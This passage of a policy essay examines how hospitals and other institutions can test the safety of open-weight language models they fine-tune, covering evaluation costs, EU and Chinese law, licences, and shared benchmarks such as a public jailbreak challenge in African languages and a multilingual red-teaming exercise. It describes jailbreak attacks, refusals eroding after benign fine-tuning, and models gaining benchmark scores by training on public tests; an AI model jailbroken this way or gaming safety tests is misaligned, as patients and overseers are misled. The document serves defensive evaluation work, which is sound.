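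The proposal also depends on developers reporting honestly. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by the repositories, which could remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Critics might add that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to help their recipients. Chae and colleagues reply that people who read model cards are technically capable. That may be true at a software company but is doubtful at a hospital with two IT staff.

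### What a modest test costs in staff time

Suppose an evaluator gives the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts to the starting and adapted models in four languages, and repeats the test with three generation seeds:

440 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 10,560 answers

A judge model labels all the answers, and people check 5% of them, or 528. At two minutes each, this takes 17.6 hours. Few people read all four languages, so four readers might check 132 answers each, taking about 4.4 hours per person. Measuring how often readers agree requires a second reader for each language, which would double the total to about 35 hours.

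Computing is a smaller problem. If each answer has 300 tokens and one GPU generates 50 tokens a second, it can produce all the answers unattended in just under 18 hours. Running the judge model takes additional time.

The 17.6 hours do not include two larger jobs. If the prompts exist only in English, someone has to translate them into the other three languages, and checking the 1,320 translations at two minutes each would take 44 hours. Staff should also read the answers whose labels changed between the two models. If 16% change, as in the earlier worked example, one round of the test produces about 280 pairs of answers, which take another 19 hours to read. With one reader per language, the whole test takes about 80 hours, or two working weeks.

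A 5% check is good enough to measure the judge's overall accuracy but not its accuracy on each model in each language. If the judge grades 90% of the 528 checked answers correctly, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points. For one model in one language, only 66 answers are checked and the margin is about seven points. The check could therefore miss a higher error rate on answers written in the adapted model's style.

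A small hospital could do the part of the evaluation that is in its own language without outside help. One nurse could check the 132 answers in an afternoon, and others could write ordinary patient questions and decide which warnings the answers need. The IT staff could run both models if they had the files and a script. The hospital would probably need help with adversarial prompts, the other languages and the judge, and it could share that work with other institutions.

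### Modifying a model under EU law

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from a system that someone builds with it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify who is responsible for a model after someone fine-tunes it. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines.

Under those guidelines, a modifier takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the modifier cannot find or estimate that compute, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², as the law firm Freshfields explains.

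Few adapting institutions will come close. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. N-ATLaS has eight billion parameters and about 392 million training tokens, so one pass through the data takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.92 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 1,800 times below the threshold. The nurses' answers would need far less computing again.

The amount of computing is a poor guide to the effect on safety, since full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples has removed most of a model's refusals. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that institutions have quickly changed what open-weight models can do with fairly small datasets. Even a modifier above the threshold would only have to document the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

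The hospital may also have no right to the information it needs from the original developer. The Act normally requires developers to give documentation to those who build on their models, but it exempts those who release a model without charge under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model small enough for the hospital is probably well below that threshold. N-ATLaS would probably not qualify for the exemption, because its licence caps free use.

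The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2025, as Llama 3.1 did, have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a hospital's assistant becomes high-risk

The Act places heavier duties on the provider of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an institution becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

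The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the first provider to give the new one technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This would help a hospital considerably, but the duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the terms of use could be enough to do that.

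Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model. It exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. A hospital that downloads a model from a public repository has nobody to negotiate with, and the article does not make clear whether publishing a model counts as supplying it. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

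Whether the hospital's assistant is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An assistant that assesses symptoms or advises a patient on a dose probably meets this definition, while one that only handles appointments probably doesn't.

An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs an assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need one. Most class I devices, which are the simplest, do not, and neither do devices that a hospital makes for its own use. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* explains that these in-house devices are exempt from most device rules if no equivalent approved device meets the patients' needs.

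A company could therefore face heavy duties for selling the same assistant that a hospital could build under light ones. The exemption spares small hospitals a lot of paperwork, but it also means nobody outside the hospital has to check the assistant. The district hospital might not qualify, because a university trained the model and patients also use the assistant from home. The AI Act's transparency rules apply even to an exempt assistant.

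A system can also be high-risk because its use appears on a separate list in the Act. According to the National Law Review, the list covers AI in education and employment, among other fields, so a university that adapts a model to assess students should check whether that use is listed.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and the law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 August 2028 for most AI medical devices. The rules for hospitals may change again before then, because a proposed revision of device law would make that law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The Council of the EU reported in June 2026 that the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position on the revision in early 2027.

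The amendment also weakened a duty that directly affects safety capacity. Institutions that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough; they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Chinese rules for hospitals

Chinese law treats medical AI as an aid to doctors. A qualified doctor must make the final diagnosis, and national rules on online care from 2022 forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Wang and Zhou reviewed the rules in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* in November 2025. By then, more than 830 hospitals had installed DeepSeek. If a locally installed model contributes to a misdiagnosis, Wang and Zhou expect the hospital and its doctors to be liable for negligent treatment more often than the developer is for a faulty product.

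Rules on medical devices also apply, including guidance on reviewing deep-learning software. The most specific guidance on installing DeepSeek is an expert consensus from March 2025, which Wang and Zhou class as industry self-regulation. It advises hospitals to assess clinical needs, data and infrastructure, and legal and ethical risks before installing the model. As Wang and Zhou describe it, a hospital could complete all three assessments without testing the model.

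The threat of liability gives a Chinese hospital a strong reason to test its model, but does not provide translations of test prompts like those made for Hausa, staff who can run the tests, or information about how DeepSeek trained the model to refuse requests.

### What licences disclaim

Most licences for open-weight models include no guarantee of safety. Chae and colleagues found that 307 of the 500 models used permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Both licences disclaim warranties and limit the developer's liability. Unless national law overrides these terms, a hospital is unlikely to get compensation from the developer if the assistant gives a dangerous answer.

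Some developers also restrict how people may use their models. Meta includes its use policy in the Llama licence, and a breach can end the user's right to use the model. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen but does not mention it in the model cards. Most Qwen models carry the Apache licence, which grants broad rights that conflict with such restrictions. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that users could find only by following a link.

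An adapted model can inherit licence terms from more than one source. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output, carry both the MIT licence and the licence of the model DeepSeek started from. The hospital therefore needs to know which model its own was built from, for legal reasons as well as for its safety test.

### Whether the duty should fall on the institution or the developer

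The main argument for making the adapting institution responsible is that it chose to change the model and can switch it off. It also knows the patients, the language and the purpose. A developer cannot test every dataset someone might use, and it cannot recall a faulty copy. If Meta were liable for every altered version of Llama, it might stop publishing weights, and hospitals that work in languages neglected by commercial services would lose one of their few options.

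The main argument for making the developer responsible for evaluation is that a hospital with a legal duty to evaluate may still be unable to do it. The district hospital may not have 80 hours of staff time for each new version, and a strict duty might lead it to abandon the assistant while its staff turn to public chatbots that the hospital has not tested. Some of the adapted model's weakness also comes from the developer's own safety training, which can be shallow. It would take less work for one developer to discover this than for hundreds of hospitals to do so separately.

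Developers could do more without foreseeing every use. Casper and colleagues call for tests of how models behave after harmful tampering. A developer could extend these tests to harmless data by fine-tuning its model on several ordinary datasets and publishing how much less often it refuses afterward. It could also release a few hundred safety examples for others to mix into their training data, since 50 examples preserved most refusals in one experiment.

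These duties would burden small developers such as Awarri. Chae and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for more capable models, and existing laws use computing thresholds to do this. California's law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers that also have over $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Such thresholds make sense for catastrophic risks, but they exclude nearly every model that a district hospital could run.

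Assigning each duty to whoever has the necessary information would be more practical. The developer would publish how its model responds to harmless fine-tuning, and whoever changes the weights would name the starting checkpoint and compare the adapted model with it. The hospital would test the final file with its own patients' questions and decide whether to use it. The hospital can get the comparison without waiting for new laws by making the checkpoint's name, the separate LoRA adapter and the paired test results conditions of its agreement with the university group.

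## Shared test sets, laboratories and networks

Testing one adapted model in four languages takes about 80 hours of staff time, and a second hospital with a different model would repeat much of that work. Institutions could share judge models, test prompts, software, computing, expert reviewers, incident reports and the authority to certify a model, but sharing some of these saves more than sharing others.

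In the four-language test, staff spent 44 hours checking translated prompts and about 37 hours reading answers. Hospitals can share the translations, but each has to read the answers its own adapted model produces. Twenty hospitals would need about 1,610 hours in total if they worked separately, and about 780 if they shared translations.

Shared incident reports help hospitals find faults that are too rare for one hospital to notice. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, a hospital that receives 100 questions a day will encounter the fault about once in 100 days. Twenty such hospitals together would encounter it about every five days. Sharing reports helps only with faults their models share, such as those inherited from the same starting model.

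### A benchmark made from 42,000 attacks

In March and April 2026, GSMA and Zindi ran a public challenge to find prompts that make language models misbehave in African languages, with $5,000 in prize money. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) lists a target model for each language, including N-ATLaS for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Developers had already released all the target models, and several were local adaptations.

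The 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks. *Final Scores Are Live*, a Zindi post by meganomaly (2026), explains how the organisers reduced these to 4,216. They first removed entries with missing or invalid labels. They then used software that compares meaning across languages to remove near-copies, including similar prompts from different participants. Next, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5 scored each remaining attack out of 20, with Claude Sonnet settling disagreements. The scores were based on whether the attack was valid, whether the target had really failed, whether the participant had classified the attack correctly, and whether it was non-trivial and specific to a culture. Finally, the organisers kept only the attacks that worked consistently when they repeated them under controlled settings. Refusals and garbled answers did not count as successes.

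The repeated runs are a strength, since a single run can easily mislabel a prompt. The scoring is weaker because it relied on judge models, and the post mentions no check by native speakers. In the Hausa study described earlier, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could barely answer in Hausa, and here a model from the same family judged Hausa attacks. The English version that participants had to supply with each prompt would have helped, but the judges still had to interpret the target model's answer. Native speakers did label the prompts in AfriGuard, the dataset for training guard models.

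The filtering also limits what the benchmark can measure. It includes only attacks that worked against a target, so N-ATLaS would fail nearly all the attacks that participants aimed at it, however safe it was in general. Comparing it with Llama on those attacks would be unfair to N-ATLaS. If the hospital fine-tuned N-ATLaS, the hospital's version could look safer than the original merely because participants had not aimed at it. The benchmark is most useful to an institution whose starting model was not a target.

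According to GSMA, 21.6% of the attacks are in Hausa and 7.7% concern unsafe medical advice. That is about 910 attacks in Hausa and 325 on medical advice. If Hausa's share is the same among the medical attacks, about 70 of them are in Hausa. With 70 prompts, and the same share of changed answers as in the earlier worked example, a hospital could reliably detect only a loss of about 13 percentage points or more. To detect a smaller loss, it would have to add medical prompts of its own.

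### Where judges and people disagreed

Government institutes have also pooled their reviewers. Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with public bodies from Kenya, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Britain and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. A judge model labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language checked the labels.

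Human labelers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The results don't show which model got which score. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, and for at least one of them, only about half the answers to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Other languages were sometimes safer than English. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

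The table shows how often the judge and the human reviewers gave different labels.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Disagreement this large can create or hide a difference of 10 to 15 points between languages. It arose most often when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. People marked such answers unacceptable, but the judge often accepted them because of the warning. A hospital should check for the same error, since a model fine-tuned on careful nurses' answers may learn to put a warning in front of almost anything.

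An early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), stressed judge errors in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The final figures fit that account poorly, since disagreement between the judge model and human reviewers was highest in Japanese, which has plenty of text online, and low in Kiswahili, which has far less. Some of the variation may come from differences between the reviewers. A different institute labelled each language or small group of languages, most languages had few reviewers, and the institutes did little cross-checking, so a strict team's labels would make the judge model look less accurate in that language.

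A hospital therefore can't assume that an LLM judge works in its patients' language just because it works in a similar one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers that covers whether people evaluated at least some answers in each language, and whether the researchers recorded the evaluators' language skills, expertise and conflicts of interest.

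The exercise tested only released models, but its prompts and measures are public in Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing software. A hospital with Kiswahili-speaking patients could run them on its own adapted model, although none of the five subjects is medical advice. The institutes also found that agreeing on a common format before testing saved time afterwards, compared with an exercise the previous November.

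### The Open Source Model Safety Index

The joint exercise gave one set of results for two models. Netan Mangal, a research engineer at a British AI security company, has proposed a public index that would track many open-weight models over time in the same way. *Open Source Model Safety Index*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, asks for $13,400 to expand the index from one model to more than 20 in three to four months.

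The index would score resistance to jailbreaks, harmful capability, resistance to hidden instructions in documents, calibration of uncertainty, and safety when the model acts as an agent. Most of the money would pay for computing, with $8,000 for GPUs and $2,000 for judge models. Mangal would take no salary and would work on the index alongside a full-time job. The listed costs add up to $14,300, but the stated total leaves out $900 for coffee and energy drinks.

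The most useful part of the proposal for an adapting institution is a pilot that would fine-tune some of the models and measure how much safety they lose. A hospital choosing between two starting models could then pick the one that better retains its refusals after training, which ordinary safety scores do not measure. The proposal does not specify the training data, the languages or the number of training seeds. In an earlier experiment, changing only the seed moved one model's compliance rate by nine points, so a pilot that trained each model once could rank them wrongly.

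The index's budget of $670 a model includes nothing for human reviewers, so every score would depend on judge models. The timetable covers only 10 to 15 models, and a hospital could not submit its own even if the index were fully funded. Mangal received $2,000 from the training organisation BlueDot Impact in July 2026. The appeal on Manifund had no bids at one stage, but another researcher later posted a recommendation there.

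### Community evaluation in India and beyond

Samiksha, an evaluation project in India, used far more human labour. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran it with Microsoft Research and Karya, which has a large network of data workers. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations.

The project began with interviews in which civil society organisations working in fields such as health, education and farming explained what people might ask a chatbot. Karya's workers used the interviews to write the queries, then compared answers from several commercial and open-source models for clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness. The organisations then reviewed a sample of the workers' judgments. CIP says these matched expert opinion, but its summary gives no rate of agreement.

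One person working full time would need about ten months to do 100,000 evaluations at one minute each, so a single hospital could not repeat the project. A hospital could copy the method on a small scale by asking nurses and patients' groups what people really ask. CIP says that Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka are interested and that Sri Lanka has run a small version.

Samiksha's criteria cover the quality of ordinary answers, and choosing the better of two answers is a weak test of safety. HelpMum's doctors, for example, liked its faulty vaccination model about as much as the original. A hospital using this method should ask reviewers to mark dangerous errors separately from their preferences.

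CIP and Karya are also working on multilingual benchmarks with a new research network. It launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The founders include the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who heads Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon and that civil society groups could fill part of the gap.

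The network announced five projects for its first year. Besides the benchmarks, they cover gender-related harms, government procurement, evaluation methods, and whether existing AI tools meet the needs of clinicians. The procurement work might help a ministry require a supplier to name the checkpoint it started from and provide test results. At the launch, the founders did not state a budget or announce a service to which a hospital could send its model.

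Two speakers at the launch raised problems that money alone would not solve. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how community evaluation could cover thousands of languages and be repeated as models change. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once and urged them to coordinate. If each network writes its own Hausa test with its own labels, hospitals will have several small tests whose results they cannot combine.

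### What the Singapore Consensus offers

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets research priorities but does not provide testing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 contributors after a meeting in May. The priorities include safety benchmarks in many languages, shared incident reporting and secure infrastructure for outside evaluators.

On open-weight models, the consensus concentrates on deliberate misuse. It calls for pre-release tests that retrain a model to cause harm, methods that remove dangerous knowledge durably, and tools that trace where a harmful model came from. Some of this research would also help a hospital that weakens a model's refusals by accident, because a safeguard that survives deliberate tampering should usually survive fine-tuning on 3,000 nurses' answers too. The consensus may also guide funders, but it commits no money to this work.

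### Assurance laboratories in the United States

American hospitals came closest to having a shared laboratory for medical AI. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of laboratories to test AI products before hospitals bought them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, promoted a network of roughly 30 laboratories and promised two by the end of 2024. CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025.

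Members had never settled who would pay, how the laboratories would handle conflicts of interest, or how poorer hospitals would get the results. Anderson later said clinicians turned out to care more about monitoring AI after installation than about testing it before purchase. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told Anderson that overseeing a handful of models already cost millions of dollars a year.

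Politics also played a part, but the unanswered questions about money and demand are a more likely cause of the laboratories' failure. Republican lawmakers criticised the role of large technology companies in 2024. In October 2025, months after CHAI had given up the laboratories, two senior health officials accused it of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and Microsoft and Amazon then left.

A smaller service did open, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. BeeKeeperAI, a company that CHAI certified, tests developers' algorithms on patient records from Mount Sinai and Morehouse medical schools. Each algorithm runs on the records in a secure environment, so neither side has to hand its property to the other. The service began with algorithms for heart failure and did not offer to validate algorithms on hospitals' own data. Developers could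 decide whether to publish the results. Mount Sinai had also invested in BeeKeeperAI, which is an example of the conflicts that CHAI's members had worried about.

The American Heart Association is building a similar laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease. Neither service is designed for a chatbot that answers patients' questions in a minority language.

CHAI now mainly provides guidance. It has published playbooks on managing AI, which HIT Consultant (2026) presents as usable by small clinics. In July 2026 it also began an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). These can help a hospital decide who should approve and monitor an assistant, but they do not provide staff to read its answers.

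Other organisations have started to offer AI certification. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, opened one to any healthcare organisation in June 2026, as Fierce Healthcare reports. URAC, another accreditor, awarded its first AI certificates to three companies in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). URAC's standards concern how an organisation governs AI. A hospital could meet such standards without knowing whether its latest adapted model refuses fewer harmful requests than the previous one.

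Interest in monitoring is growing. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November ECRI, a US nonprofit, was seeking hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after installation. ECRI's head urged buyers to decide how they would detect failures and who could take a device offline. US states are also setting up schemes to test healthcare AI under supervision. CHAI's CEO, Anderson, told Hughes in December that the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that the tools work (*CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026).

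### A European facility that takes clients' models

TEF-Health, a testing service funded by the European Union, comes closer to what the hospital needs. It is a network of 52 hospitals, universities and testing organisations with a budget of €60 million, and it accepts AI systems from companies and research organisations. Its catalogue lists 72 online services. In one of them, clients send their models to a secure environment at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden for testing on genetic data.

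The Belgian partners publish their prices in TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026). One charges €1,000 to €1,300 a day to evaluate an AI model's performance, and another charges €175 an hour for AI evaluation. At those rates, the 80-hour test would cost between €10,000 and €14,000, several times the price of the hospital's workstation. None of the Belgian service descriptions mentions refusals or language models, so the hospital would have to agree on a suitable test with the partner first. It might also have to provide its own readers of the patients' language.

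The facility exists mainly to help small companies bring products to market. They pay reduced rates or, for some services, nothing. A French call for projects, Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health* (2026), offered free support between January and April, but only to small and medium-sized companies. A public hospital would probably not qualify. According to Karolinska Institutet's *TEF-Health Sweden*, anyone can use the services, so a hospital could pay full price, or the university group could apply as a research organisation.

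The table compares the schemes by whether they would test the hospital's own adapted model.

| Scheme | Status | What it tests | The hospital's adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA and Zindi benchmark | Finished in May 2026 | Released models, some of them local adaptations | Only if the hospital runs the prompts itself |
| Joint exercise in ten languages | Finished | Two released models | Only if the hospital runs the prompts itself |
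| Safety Index | Seeking money | Released models and fine-tuned copies of some | No |
| Samiksha | Carried out in India | Commercial and open-source models | No, but a hospital can copy the method |
| Global South network | Projects announced | Existing tools | No service announced |
| BeeKeeperAI | Opened in 2025 | Developers' medical algorithms, starting with heart failure | No |
| TEF-Health | Funded until the end of 2027 | Clients' own AI systems | Yes, usually for a fee |

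Singapore has also run the Global AI Assurance Pilot. CADE's *Singapore unveils new AI governance initiatives to strengthen global safety standards* describes it as testing generative AI applications. These are closer to the hospital's finished assistant than a downloaded model is.

### Public tests and private records

Once a test is public, developers may train on it, and scores then improve without the model becoming safer. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that translating the test does not solve this problem. If a model has learned the English original, its score on the Hausa version may improve too. The university group could accidentally spoil a test by taking its 150 safety examples from the benchmark that the hospital later uses.

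Mangal's answer is to keep a second set of prompts private and publish the difference between a model's scores on the public and private sets. This method can reliably detect only large differences. If a model complies with 10% of 440 public prompts, it would have to comply with more than about 16.5% of 100 equally difficult private prompts before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. The private prompts also have to change from time to time, because each test reveals them to whoever runs the model.

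Privacy law is less of an obstacle to shared testing than it may seem, because a refusal test needs no patient records. A shared laboratory can send its prompts and software to the hospital. Sending the adapted model to an outside laboratory is riskier, because it could disclose any patients' names the model learned in training.

If a laboratory keeps its test prompts private and a hospital keeps its model private, neither can run the tests alone. Bengio and colleagues recommend infrastructure in which evaluators cannot read the model's weights and the model's owner cannot see which tests they run. BeeKeeperAI's secure environment shows that part of this is practical. A district hospital would find it simpler to use public prompts and a few dozen that its own nurses write and never publish.

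### Harms that translation misses

The joint exercise provides the best evidence that translated tests can go wrong. Canada's reviewers used prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt meant to invite copyright infringement concerned a poem whose copyright had expired in Canada, so a helpful answer did no harm. Machine translation also mixed Mandarin into the Cantonese, and a native speaker had to correct the text heavily.

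At the Global South network's launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a phrase some women use to report that their waters have broken, which translates literally as "thrown away water". An assistant that misses the meaning may mistake an emergency for a remark about housework. Local nurses would think of the phrase at once, but a test translated from English would never contain it.

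Tests that local people write are harder to compare between languages, because a higher score in Hausa than in Yoruba may only mean that the Hausa prompts were easier. This is acceptable for the hospital, which needs to compare two models in one language. A ministry choosing a model for several languages would also need some translated prompts. The MSafeTemp experiments showed that even good local prompts miss some failures that generic ones catch.

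### When the money ends

EBRAINS's *TEF-Health* says the facility's present funding ends on 31 December 2027. The facility plans to continue from 2028, but hospitals don't yet know on what terms. The Safety Index depends on one person's spare time, and CHAI's laboratory project ended before most of the laboratories were set up.

Prompts and software outlast their funding better than laboratories do. A hospital that has downloaded the joint exercise's prompts can keep using them if the institutes stop cooperating, although the prompts will slowly become less useful as developers train on them and attackers find new methods. Expert reviewers are the hardest to keep. Funders who want lasting results might do more good by paying a few nurses and linguists in each language to update a small test every year than by paying for one large collection.

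### Who decides what counts as safe

People who write a shared test influence what developers aim for. CHAI's critics, including the investment firm a16z, feared that large companies would use its laboratories to keep smaller rivals out of the market. CIP makes a related argument about language and culture, that institutions far from the users should not define good performance. CIP's project included Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI services, so community evaluation does not entirely avoid the problem.

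Reviewers in the joint exercise found that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers of those languages would consider impolite. A test that counts only a plain "no" as a refusal would mark many of those answers as failures.

The opposite risk is that each institution writes itself an easy test and passes it. HelpMum's doctors evaluated their employer's models and still reported a bad result, but other institutions may be less candid. A shared test limits an institution's ability to choose easy questions, and an outside group can repeat the test.

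Institutions can share prompts and labels but set their own pass marks. If the organisers publish results for each subject and language, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, a hospital can leave out ordinary medical questions that a general test expects a model to refuse. It should publish that choice with its score so that the next hospital considering the model can decide whether it agrees.
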